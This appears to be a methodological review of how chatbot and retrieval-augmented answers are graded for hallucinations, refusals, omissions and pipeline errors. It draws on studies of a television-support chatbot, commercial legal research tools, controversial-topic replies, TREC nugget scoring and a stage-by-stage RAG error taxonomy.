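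Adobe's levels are closer to what a company wants to know, but they require graders to guess what users would notice. Maharaj and colleagues point out that an expert and a novice would notice different things. To make the judgment easier, they replaced it with a decision tree of simpler questions whose answers determine the severity. When annotators disagree, an expert adjudicator reviews the case and makes the final decision.

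An adjudicator for the television study would have reviewed 258 answers: the 255 with a two-to-one split and the three with no majority. This review might have caught errors that only one grader noticed, but it would have made more than a third of the final labels depend on one person. It also wouldn't have helped with any errors that all three graders missed.

### Results for the seven chatbots

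The final labels for each chatbot's 100 answers were:

| Chatbot | Halluci­nation | Non-answer | Partial answer | IDK – bad | Disfluent | Other | IDK – good | Good | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on its own questions and answers, plus 100 abstentions | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 31 | 60 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 59 | 88 |
| Llama trained on its own questions and answers | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 26 | 56 | 82 |
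| Llama trained on questions and answers from GPT-4o | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 56 | 78 |
| Llama without extra training | 13 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 51 | 75 |
| Llama trained on answers that GPT-4o corrected | 13 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 19 | 51 | 70 |
| Llama trained on answers that the first author corrected | 14 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 48 | 69 |

"Acceptable" is the sum of "good" and "IDK – good". Both underlying models date from 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

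The two chatbots trained on people's questions did slightly worse than Llama without extra training, while the three trained on questions written by a language model did better. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people's questions were more varied and less familiar to the model, which made it harder to learn from a few hundred examples.

Most of the differences come from the forum questions:

| Chatbot | Acceptable, manual questions (of 50) | Acceptable, forum questions (of 50) | Hallucinations, manual | Hallucinations, forum |
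|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, own questions and answers, plus 100 abstentions | 47 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 41 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama, own questions and answers | 46 | 36 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama, questions and answers from GPT-4o | 46 | 32 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama without extra training | 42 | 33 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 40 | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama, answers corrected by the first author | 40 | 29 | 4 | 10 |

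The best and worst chatbots are only seven answers apart on the manual questions, but 15 apart on the forum questions. Adding 100 abstentions to the training data produced eight more acceptable forum answers but only one more acceptable manual answer. It also shortened the chatbot's forum answers by 39% on average and its manual answers by only 6%.

In the detailed figures for the forum questions, the labels for the chatbot trained on GPT-4o's questions and answers add up to 51 instead of 50, because they include a non-answer that is missing from the combined results. This error doesn't affect the number of acceptable answers.

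FactScore, the automatic measure that splits an answer into small claims, gives some independent support for the graders' results on the manual questions. It also ranked the chatbot with the added abstentions first, at 0.946. GPT-4o scored 0.932, untrained Llama scored 0.908, and the two chatbots trained on people's questions scored below 0.90.

### Testing 91 against 75

Lewis and colleagues report one significant result from the human grading, which is that the best chatbot gave more acceptable answers than untrained Llama (91 versus 75). They used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both chatbots were equally good. The test statistic was 9.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.0026).

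This test treats the 200 answers as independent, but both chatbots answered the same 100 questions. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It ignores questions on which both chatbots succeeded or both failed, and looks only at those where one did better. If b is the number of questions that only the best chatbot answered acceptably, and c is the number that only untrained Llama did, the test statistic is

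(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

The paper doesn't report b or c, but its totals limit their possible values. The difference b − c must be 91 − 75 = 16. The best chatbot failed on only nine questions, so c is between 0 and 9, and b is between 16 and 25. The statistic is therefore between about 7.5 (256 ÷ 34) and 16. Even the lowest value is significant, so the conclusion still holds.

The ranking rule can't overturn this finding either. It affected only three answers in the whole study and classified all three as errors. Even if all three were untrained Llama's and were really acceptable, the comparison would be 91 against 78, which is still significant by the original test.

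The evidence that the best chatbot hallucinated less is weaker, although reducing hallucination was the study's main aim. Hallucinations fell from 13 with untrained Llama to 6 with the best chatbot, but the same chi-squared test gives only 2.85, with a p-value of about 0.09. McNemar's statistic can't be calculated exactly without the individual labels, because it depends on how many questions both chatbots hallucinated on. It could be anywhere from 2.6 (not significant), if they hallucinated on entirely different questions, to 7.0 (significant), if the best chatbot hallucinated only on questions where untrained Llama did too.

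The other nine points of the improvement came from partial answers, which fell from six to none, and answers labeled "other", which fell from five to two. The 16-point gain is therefore better evidence that the answers improved generally than that the chatbot hallucinated less.

Some of the study's other comparisons are also uncertain. The 100 added abstentions raised the number of acceptable answers from 82 to 91, which is just short of statistical significance (chi-squared = 3.5). Llama gave 82 acceptable answers when trained on its own questions and answers, and 78 when trained on GPT-4o's. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are comparable. But with 100 answers from each chatbot, the data are consistent with anything from a 15-point advantage for Llama's own material to a 7-point disadvantage, if we treat the answers as independent, so they can't rule out a difference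 large enough to matter to a company.

More questions would have helped, but Lewis and colleagues judged that 100 was the most they could ask of unpaid volunteers, who each had to read seven answers per question. With FactScore, they could use 534 questions, which was enough to find a significant difference between two training data mixtures that scored 0.910 and 0.883.

Researchers can also reduce the number of human labels they need by carefully choosing which conversations to grade. Maharaj and colleagues used an algorithm to select conversations that together represented all of their assistant's traffic. By grading 100 of these, they estimated the rates of different errors as accurately as by grading 125 chosen at random. With larger samples, they needed up to 30% fewer conversations.

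## Refusals and omissions: legal research tools and controversial questions

A chatbot can fail someone without writing anything false, by refusing to answer or by leaving out what the person needed. These failures were rare in the television study, where 26 of the 700 answers were partial answers or wrong abstentions. Legal research tools refuse far more often, which makes their hallucination rates hard to interpret.

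In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from retrieved documents: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools, had said that Westlaw's tool cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers put the same 202 questions to each tool and to GPT-4, which answered without retrieved documents. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts such as the year of a decision. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong.

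### Correctness first, then sources

Graders first decided whether a response was correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made a response incorrect, even if the statement had little to do with the question. "Refusal" also covered replies that contained only irrelevant information, so the category combined what the television study calls abstentions and non-answers.

Only correct responses went on to the second test, which was whether the cited sources supported the main claims. The paper illustrates the labels with a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

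| Response | Correctness | Grounding | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucination |
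| "I'm sorry, but I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

If a response had one claim without a citation and another with a wrong one, graders gave it the more serious label, "misgrounded".

"Hallucination" here means a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. A tool can therefore hallucinate even when its answer matches the retrieved passage, for example by repeating a decision that a higher court has since overruled. Magesh and colleagues chose this standard because legal databases are full of documents that no longer apply or apply only in some places.

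Despite its name, the "incomplete" label doesn't include partial answers. Graders had a separate label for responses that contained nothing false but missed something relevant. In the example from their instructions, someone asks whether police in California must tell drivers why they are stopping them, and the response says yes without mentioning the state law that requires it. Magesh and colleagues merged these responses into "correct" before calculating their results, so a response that covered half of a question and cited a suitable source for that half would count as accurate.

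Some omissions did count as hallucinations. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime and cited *Byrd v. State*, but didn't mention that the court had struck down the law in that case. This omission made the response false because it presented the law as still in force.

### One grader per response

Three graders divided the 808 responses among themselves, so there was no majority vote. To check their work, a fourth grader used only the written instructions to label 48 responses, without seeing the earlier labels or talking to the others about them. This is close to the test Krippendorff recommends.

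The fourth grader chose the same final label for 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders and corrects for chance, was 0.77. That is higher than the television graders' alpha of 0.625, although choosing among three final labels is easier than choosing among eight. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

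At the observed rate, a different grader would have assigned about one label in seven differently. Some of these differences would cancel out in a tool's totals. When Magesh and colleagues later rechecked every response labeled a hallucination, the results hardly changed.

### How refusing lowers the hallucination rate

The last column of this table leaves out incomplete responses and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations:

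| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucinations among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate responses as Ask Practical Law AI, although the two tools are equally safe if judged only by hallucinations, with 34 each.

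If GPT-4 had refused 60% of the questions at random, on average 19% of its responses would have been accurate, 63% incomplete and 17% hallucinations, which almost exactly matches Ask Practical Law AI's results. Ask Practical Law AI doesn't refuse at random, but the comparison shows that its 17% hallucination rate is no evidence that its answers are more reliable than GPT-4's.

Ask Practical Law AI's 46% hallucination rate on the questions it answered is uncertain because the "incomplete" category includes correct answers without citations, which the published totals don't separate from refusals. If many of the 128 incomplete responses were uncited answers, the rate would be lower.

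Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles about legal practice by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two tools also search cases and statutes. Its articles probably didn't contain the answers to many of the questions, so refusing those was reasonable. A grader using the television study's labels might have marked those refusals "IDK – good". Magesh and colleagues instead judged the tools by what a lawyer would get from them.

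The questions with a false premise show the problem most clearly. One asks for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. These are the results for all 22:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Lexis+ AI | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 16 | 1 | 5 |
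| Ask Practical Law AI | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Ask Practical Law AI had the fewest hallucinations but gave only one accurate response. For these questions, the grade depended heavily on how the tool worded its reply. Graders were to mark "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, because no such case exists, but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. A lawyer might not notice the difference, but only the first reply implies that the tool searched.

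Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how bad a hallucination is. Suppose an accurate response earns one point, an incomplete one earns nothing, and a hallucination costs *k* points:

- Lexis+ AI: 131 − 34*k*
- Westlaw AI-Assisted Research: 85 − 66*k*
- Ask Practical Law AI: 40 − 34*k*

Lexis+ AI scores higher than Ask Practical Law AI at any value of *k*. Ask Practical Law AI scores higher than Westlaw only if *k* is above about 1.4, where both scores are negative. So for a lawyer who worries enough about hallucinations to prefer Ask Practical Law AI to Westlaw, a tool that refuses every question would be better than either on this scoring.

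Short answers also lower the hallucination rate, because one false statement is enough to make a response count as a hallucination. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. If errors were spread evenly through the text, the rates in the last column of the first table would come to roughly 10% per 100 words for Lexis+ AI, 15% for Westlaw and 30% for Ask Practical Law AI. By that measure Westlaw is much closer to Lexis+ AI than it is by overall rate, though a lawyer still has to check the whole of each longer response.

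### Old versions and newer tests

The figures apply to the products as they were in spring 2024. Magesh and colleagues ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 (the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo) between March 22 and April 22, and on Westlaw's tool in late May. LexisNexis then released a second generation of Lexis+ AI, which the study doesn't cover. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the results with caution.

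Newer tests aren't a direct replacement. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a test in which both legal and general-purpose AI systems matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research, but the test covered different products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast, and that the evaluations measure different tasks. An accuracy score alone also doesn't show whether the remaining responses were refusals or falsehoods.

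Some recent evidence suggests the problem has persisted. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, though a single case cannot be used to estimate how often the tool is wrong.

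*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that vendors now market AI surveys of all fifty states' laws as reducing the risk of missing a relevant provision. Such a survey could overlook one state's statute without containing a false sentence, and graders using the labels in *Hallucination-Free?* could still call it accurate. Testing these products therefore requires a way to grade omissions.

### Coverage errors

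Omissions are easier to grade when there is a complete list of what the answer should contain. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), Chang, Tomanek and colleagues had such a list for questions like whether abortion should be legal. They wanted a chatbot to answer without taking sides, so they gave it one to three arguments for each side from the debate website ProCon and had it present them all. The chatbot used a version of LaMDA, a Google model long out of date, so the study is useful today mainly for its grading method.

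A reply had a hallucination if it contained an argument that wasn't on the list. It had a "coverage error" if it completely left out an argument that was. The researchers labeled the replies themselves, then hired ten outside graders to label 274 of them again, with five graders on each:

| | Hallucinations | Coverage errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside graders' majority vote matched the researchers' label | 90% | 94% |
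| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The labels for coverage errors meet Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions, but the labels for hallucinations do not. The alphas are the better guide because errors were uncommon, appearing in only about 20% of replies in one early batch.

The graders may have agreed more about omissions than about hallucinations because omissions are easier to check. A grader can find an omission by looking in the reply for each of at most six arguments. Finding a hallucination requires the grader to compare everything in the reply with all the arguments, and to decide whether an unfamiliar sentence makes a new point or rephrases one of them.

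The definitions also helped by covering only whole arguments. Chang and colleagues put smaller faults, such as dropping part of an argument or changing "consensus" to "unanimity", in a separate group of "ambiguous errors", and found much lower agreement when they labeled these. Partial answers from a product manual often belong to this group, because an answer may mention a procedure but skip one of its steps.

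A yes-or-no label also can't distinguish a reply that leaves out one argument of six from one that leaves out five.

### Measuring how much is missing

Nugget scoring measures omissions by degree. It comes from TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *NuggetIndex* (2026), graders first used it in TREC's question-answering tests, where they checked each answer for "nuggets", the individual facts that a complete answer should contain. In the current version, a nugget is "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is helpful but not essential. The main score is

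strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully conveyed ÷ all vital nuggets

The television study's two sample answers about Motion Lighting and the Universal Guide show how this works. The importance ratings here are invented:

| Question | Nugget | Importance | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I select Motion Lighting? | The user can adjust this setting | Vital | Yes |
| | The menu path | Vital | No |
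| | It reduces power consumption | Okay | Yes |
| What is the Universal Guide for? | Searching for shows, movies and music | Vital | Yes |
| | Personal recommendations | Okay | No |
| | Alerts about new drama series | Okay | No |

The first answer conveys one of two vital nuggets and scores 0.5. The second conveys the only vital nugget and scores 1. These scores fit the labels that Lewis and colleagues gave the answers, "partial answer" and "good". But if all three features of the Universal Guide were vital, the second answer would score only 0.33.

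*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for much broader questions. In one, the user asks how sports affect society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and how equipment and training have changed. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words.

The paper lists five nuggets for this question, three of them vital. A sample answer fully conveys one vital nugget, that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial, and partly conveys the other two, about national pride and the influence of business. It scores 1/3, or 2/3 if partly conveyed nuggets get half credit. The answer also fully conveys one of the two "okay" nuggets, which doesn't affect the score.

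NIST's assessors graded 20 sets of answers to the same 22 questions. The best system scored 0.39, so on average it fully conveyed well under half of what the assessors considered vital. The same system scored 0.70 on a second measure, which divides each question into subtopics and counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully conveys at least one of its nuggets.

When GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the same nuggets in place of people, scores rose for all 20 sets, from an average of about 0.25 to about 0.34. The systems ranked in a similar order, so GPT-4.1 seems useful for comparing them, but it evidently marked some nuggets as fully conveyed that people did not.

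Nugget scores don't measure hallucination, since an answer can contain every vital nugget and still include invented claims. TREC's graders therefore check separately whether the cited documents support each sentence. The scores also don't measure whether a chatbot was right to abstain. If the documents don't contain the answer, there are no vital nuggets to count and the score is undefined. A study of a chatbot that gets many unanswerable questions would still need a label such as "IDK – good".

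### Who decides what is essential

Leaving an argument out of a reply counts as an omission only if the argument is on the list of what the reply was supposed to cover. Chang and colleagues used this to create extra examples of coverage errors for training and testing automatic detectors. They took replies that had no errors and added one more argument to each reply's list, leaving the reply unchanged.

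In TREC 2025, several language models drafted the nuggets and rated their importance. NIST's assessors then edited the drafts, and could reword a nugget, change its importance or split it into smaller ones. Splitting a nugget also affects the score. One vital nugget in the sports example states that business interests shape athletes' pay, media rights and management. If the sample answer covers only two of these three points, it gets no credit for the nugget and scores 1/3. Splitting the nugget into three vital ones would raise the score to 3/5.

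The length of the nugget list also affects the score. *RAVine* (2025) criticizes an earlier practice of keeping only a fixed number of nuggets per question, such as 30, because this discards information and distorts the scores. It proposes a limit of about 56, enough to hold all the vital nuggets for 95% of its questions. But a 400-word answer would have only about seven words for each of 56 nuggets, so a low score can mean that the list contained more than a short answer could hold.

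Developers can also design systems around the scoring. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system whose nugget recall in another TREC 2025 test rose from 0.27 to 0.33 after its developers improved the nuggets it worked from. This helps readers if the official list reflects what they need, but otherwise the system gets better at supplying facts they didn't want.

For controversial questions, the choice of which arguments to put on the graders' list is itself controversial. Chang and colleagues used arguments that ProCon's staff had selected and sorted into two sides. The researchers acknowledge that this sorting can reinforce a binary view of the world, and that leaving out arguments important to minorities can reinforce existing biases. They add that people in different countries disagree about which topics are controversial, and give gun control as an example. Adding graders wouldn't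 solve these problems, because they would all check replies against the same list.

Graders can more easily justify calling information essential in answers about legal research or television support than in answers about abortion. Court records show whether a statute has been struck down, and a lawyer who relies on the statute needs to know. A television manufacturer can watch customers follow an answer and see whether a missing step stops them. No similar test shows which arguments belong in an answer about abortion, so researchers who grade such answers should at least publish their list of essential arguments and explain who chose it.

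## A retrieval pipeline study: sorting errors by cause

An answer can leave something out because the model skipped it or because the model never received it. An engineer has to fix a different part of the system in each case, so Leung and colleagues sort errors by where they began. They built a question-answering system like those that companies use, studied its wrong answers, and named sixteen types of error, each tied to one of four stages of the system.

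### Four stages, sixteen types

The first two stages are standard. Chunking splits the text into pieces of 128 tokens, with 25 shared between neighbors, and retrieval returns the eight closest chunks. In reranking, a second language model ranks those eight by relevance to the question and passes on the top five, which become the retrieved passage. In the last stage, generation, the answer is written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same small model that most of the television chatbots used. It is instructed to reply "I don't know!" if it doesn't know.

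| Stage | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | The chunks are too small and cut off needed information |
| | Underchunking | The chunks are too large and mix several topics |
| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a fact from the words that explain it |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The search doesn't return the relevant chunks |
| | Low relevance | The search returns chunks only loosely related to the question |
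| | Semantic drift | The search matches keywords but not what the question means |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed chunk |
| | Low precision | The reranker passes on irrelevant chunks |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model gives a wrong answer when it should abstain |
| | Fabricated content | The question has an answer, but the model adds unsupported information |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses what it learned in training instead of the passage |
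| | Incomplete answer | The reply is correct but misses critical details |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misuses or misrepresents the passage |
| | Contextual misalignment | The reply is true but doesn't address the question |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or the order of events |
| | Numerical error | The model gets a calculation or quantity wrong |

The paper illustrates each type with an answer from the system. In the example of missed retrieval, someone asks about the financing of two companies, Vanguard Media Group and Energex Corp., but the top-ranked chunks are all about one of them. The reply lists Vanguard's $200 million purchase of a film studio as financing, when Vanguard had raised $100 million, so the failed search appears to the reader as a factual error.

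Two of the generation types cover answers that are true but don't help enough. When asked for the facts of M. Harris's crimes, the model replied that Harris was found guilty of homicide and sentenced to life in prison. This is contextual misalignment, because the question was about what Harris did, which was to tamper with the brakes of a business partner's car. The example of an incomplete answer is less clear, because a grader could just as well call it a non-answer. Someone asked how a dividend reflected a company's strong performance, and the reply listed the company's income and profit without explaining what the dividend showed.

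Leung and colleagues classify invented content by whether the documents answer the question. When the model's answer included a history of Parkinson's disease that wasn't in the passage, they called it fabricated content because the records did describe the patient's earlier health. If the records hadn't covered the patient's earlier health, the same invention would have been an abstention failure. A grader who has only the passage can't always tell the two types apart, since the answer may be elsewhere in the documents.

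In four of the sixteen examples, the system answered when it should have abstained. Only one, the claim that Green Fields Co. raised no funds, is classified as an abstention failure. The second is classified as underchunking, because an overlong chunk led the model to present a general risk management plan as a company's system for protecting its assets. The third is classified as low precision, because irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York led the model to say that a retailer was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The fourth is classified as parametric overreliance, because the model calculated a company's liabilities by adding and subtracting figures for acquisitions, financing and restructuring, a method it had apparently learned in training. The television graders would probably have labeled all four replies "hallucination".

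### One partial answer, four causes

Partial answers can come from any stage. Three of these four examples even ask nearly the same question, about the prison sentences of two defendants:

| Question | What the reply leaves out | Stage | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the Philippines prone to typhoons? | It faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form | Chunking | The chunk with this fact says "the country" instead of "the Philippines", so the search ranked it low |
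| What sentences did Cooper and Nelson get? | Nelson's sentence | Retrieval | The search found chunks about both cases, but none with Nelson's sentence |
| Whose sentence is longer, Price's or Torres's? | Price's sentence | Reranking | The search found the chunk with Price's sentence, but the reranker dropped it |
| What sentences did Ruiz and Ward get? | Ruiz's sentence | Generation | The model mixed up facts about the two defendants |

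A grader with the passage can often separate the last row from the others by checking whether the passage contains the missing fact. If it does, the model failed to use it. Otherwise, the fact was lost earlier, and the grader would need the original document and the eight chunks that went into the reranker to find out where.

Abstentions can be misleading in the same way. One user asks which platform a travel company introduced in April 2019, and the system replies that this is not specified. The document names the platform, but chunking had cut off the sentence. Under the television study's rules, this reply would be labeled "IDK – good", while Leung and colleagues count it as an error.

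*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reverse. An employee asks how many days of parental leave new staff get, and the chatbot says that the documents don't contain this information. The engineer suspects that the search failed. But the system's logs show that the model had received the part of the leave policy with the number of days and didn't use it. A grader with the passage would have immediately seen which stage failed.

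### Matching the types to the television labels

| Television label | Closest types |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fabricated content, abstention failure, parametric overreliance, and usually misinterpretation, chronological inconsistency and numerical error |
| Non-answer | Contextual misalignment |
| Partial answer | Incomplete answer |
| IDK – bad | None |
| Disfluent | None |
| Other | None |
| IDK – good, Good | None, because these aren't errors |

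The table omits the eight types from the first three stages because they describe errors that occur before the model writes anything. Each can lead to several of the television labels.

Disfluency has no counterpart in Leung and colleagues' categories because of how they found errors. GPT-4o checked each answer against a reference answer for missing information and factual mistakes. A correct answer in clumsy English passes this check, so nobody classifies it.

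A more serious gap is that none of the eight generation types clearly covers "IDK – bad", where the model is given the answer but says it doesn't know, as in the parental leave example. Naveed and colleagues do count such a refusal as a fault of the generation stage. "Abstention failure" sounds similar but means that the model answered when it should have abstained.

The studies also disagree about how to classify correct answers that don't come from the retrieved passage. Suppose an employee asks what GDPR stands for, the search misses the definition, and the model answers correctly from its training. Lewis and colleagues would call this a hallucination, while Leung and colleagues would not count it as an error. Naveed and colleagues, who use this example, count it as a retrieval fault because the same failure would matter for a question about the company's own procedures.

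### The human labels and the automatic classifier

Leung and colleagues labeled errors in answers to DragonBall, a set of questions about generated documents in finance, law and medicine. GPT-4o had marked 832 of the 3,108 English answers as incorrect. The researchers reviewed 406 of these and confirmed 377 as errors. For each one, they looked at the answer, the reference answer, the chunks at each stage and the source documents. They chose the earliest stage at which something went wrong, then one or more error types within that stage. They did all the labeling themselves because it requires detailed knowledge of such systems, which ruled out crowd workers.

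They then built an automatic classifier, which works backward from the answer:

1. GPT-4o-mini identifies the chunks needed to answer the question. It does this ten times, and only chunks chosen at least nine times count.
2. If more than half of the needed chunks reached the model, or if there are none, the classifier blames generation.
3. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a needed chunk, it blames reranking.
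4. Otherwise, it lists the concepts in the question. If fewer than 80% of them appear in the needed chunks, it blames chunking, and if not, retrieval.
5. GPT-4o-mini picks a type within that stage ten times, and the most frequent choice wins.

The classifier chose the same stage as the researchers for 57.8% of the errors:

| Stage chosen by the researchers | Errors | Classifier agreed |
|---|---|---|
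| Chunking | 77 (20%) | 49 (64%) |
| Retrieval | 161 (43%) | 85 (53%) |
| Reranking | 46 (12%) | 22 (48%) |
| Generation | 93 (25%) | 62 (67%) |

Always answering "retrieval" would have matched 43% of the labels. Cohen's kappa is about 0.41, compared with 0.77 for the fourth grader in the legal study. Of the 122 errors the classifier attributed to generation, the researchers had attributed 60 to an earlier stage. The classifier's second step probably contributes to this disagreement. If a question needs three chunks and only two reach the model, the classifier attributes the error to generation, even though the third chunk may contain the missing part of the answer.

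The classifier matched the researchers' error type only 40.3% of the time. Each type belongs to a single stage, so the classifier had to get the stage right to get the type right. When it got the stage right, it chose the right type about 70% of the time, so finding the stage was the harder part. Two simpler designs did worse. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers on the stage 41.1% of the time when asked to choose among all sixteen types at once, and 47.5% of the time when asked to check the stages in order from the beginning.

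The paper doesn't report agreement between the human annotators, so it's hard to know how much of the mismatch comes from the classifier and how much from cases on which two experts would also disagree. The typhoon example could be such a case, since an engineer might reasonably blame the search for not linking "the country" to the Philippines.

### How common each type was

The published totals for each type come from the classifier, so they are rough. They cover all 832 DragonBall errors and 1,222 errors on CLAPnq, a set of real questions about Wikipedia articles:

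| Type | DragonBall | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|
| Missed retrieval | 229 (28%) | 180 (15%) |
| Context mismatch | 207 (25%) | 0 |
| Misinterpretation | 178 (21%) | 607 (50%) |
| Low recall | 53 (6%) | 23 (2%) |
| Fabricated content | 34 (4%) | 87 (7%) |
| Incomplete answer | 17 (2%) | 51 (4%) |
| Contextual misalignment | 14 (2%) | 112 (9%) |
| Abstention failure | 6 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Parametric overreliance | 4 (under 1%) | 46 (4%) |
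| The other seven types | 90 (11%) | 107 (9%) |

CLAPnq has no chunking errors because its creators had already divided the articles into self-contained passages. Parametric overreliance is more common in CLAPnq than in DragonBall, probably because a model learns a lot about Wikipedia's subjects in training and nothing about DragonBall's made-up companies. The classifier chose "context mismatch" more readily than the researchers did, and they often chose "missed retrieval".

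Leung and colleagues conclude that fabricated content, "often referred to as hallucination", is relatively rare and that other errors may deserve more attention. But their category is much narrower than the television study's definition of hallucination. Adding the five other error types that would usually be called hallucination raises the share from 4% to 29% on DragonBall and from 7% to 63% on CLAPnq. Even these figures leave out inventions that followed a failed search, such as the film studio purchase, because those count as missed retrieval. For the same reason, the 2% for incomplete answers leaves out incomplete answers that followed a failed search.

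The evidence is better for the finding that most errors begin before the model writes anything. In the researchers' own labels, 75% of the errors fall in the first three stages. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 answers from five open-source systems and traced 71% of the 357 wrong ones to a fault before generation. Two language models assigned those labels, a third settled disagreements, and no human checked the labels on these answers. The share also varies with the documents. On CLAPnq, the classifier attributed 76% of the errors to generation.

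### Counting and voting when types overlap

The sixteen types are not mutually exclusive, and an early error often causes later ones. The researchers' rule assigns each answer only the earliest stage at which an error occurs, so the stage counts add up to the number of answers with errors. The type counts can add up to more, because an answer can have several types from the same stage. The rule leaves out types from later stages, much as the museum study's severity ranking left out milder errors.

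*RAGExplorer* (2026) also gives each wrong answer a single main cause, by running a fixed series of checks and stopping at the first that fails. Its retrieval check requires 70% of the needed evidence, while the classifier requires just over half. If 60% of the evidence reached the model, *RAGExplorer* would label the error a retrieval failure and the classifier would label it a generation failure. Some of the difference between two such studies' results could therefore come from their thresholds.

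Naveed and colleagues avoid this by judging every stage separately. They found 670 faults in 551 faulty runs, and 202 of those runs still ended in a correct answer.

Overlap between error types also makes the votes harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini could name only one type each time, so six votes for "missed retrieval" and four for "low relevance" could mean that it was unsure or that both types applied. All ten votes agreed for 388 of the 832 DragonBall errors. For 49 errors, no type got more than half the votes, but the most frequent type was still used as the label. "Low relevance" came first for only 33 errors and second for 107, so the main count makes it look much rarer than it is. Unanimous votes are weak evidence because all ten come from the same model.

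Human graders would face a similar problem. If three graders each name a different type of error and all three types apply, a majority vote has no winner even though nobody made a mistake. It would be better to ask a yes-or-no question about each type and take the majority answer for each. This would be more work for the graders, but it would keep every type that at least two of them saw.

### Labels for users and labels for engineers

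Labels by symptom, such as "hallucination" and "partial answer", are better for describing what users experience. Graders can apply them to a commercial product without access to its internals, as those in the legal study did. They also suit comparisons between models. Lewis and colleagues gave all seven chatbots the same passages, so retrieval couldn't explain the differences between them. Labels by cause don't transfer as easily from one system to another, since a system without a reranker can't make reranking errors.

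Engineers need the cause, because each stage has its own remedies. Leung and colleagues used their classifier's results to decide what to change. They split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and had the system retrieve more chunks and pass more of them to the model. Errors on DragonBall fell from 832 to 534:

| Stage | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
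| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |

The researchers tested the changes on the same questions they had used for the diagnosis, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Generation errors rose slightly, although nothing in that stage had changed, and cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. Some of these errors may previously have been counted as retrieval errors. If the model would have misused even a complete passage, fixing the search only moves the error from retrieval to generation.

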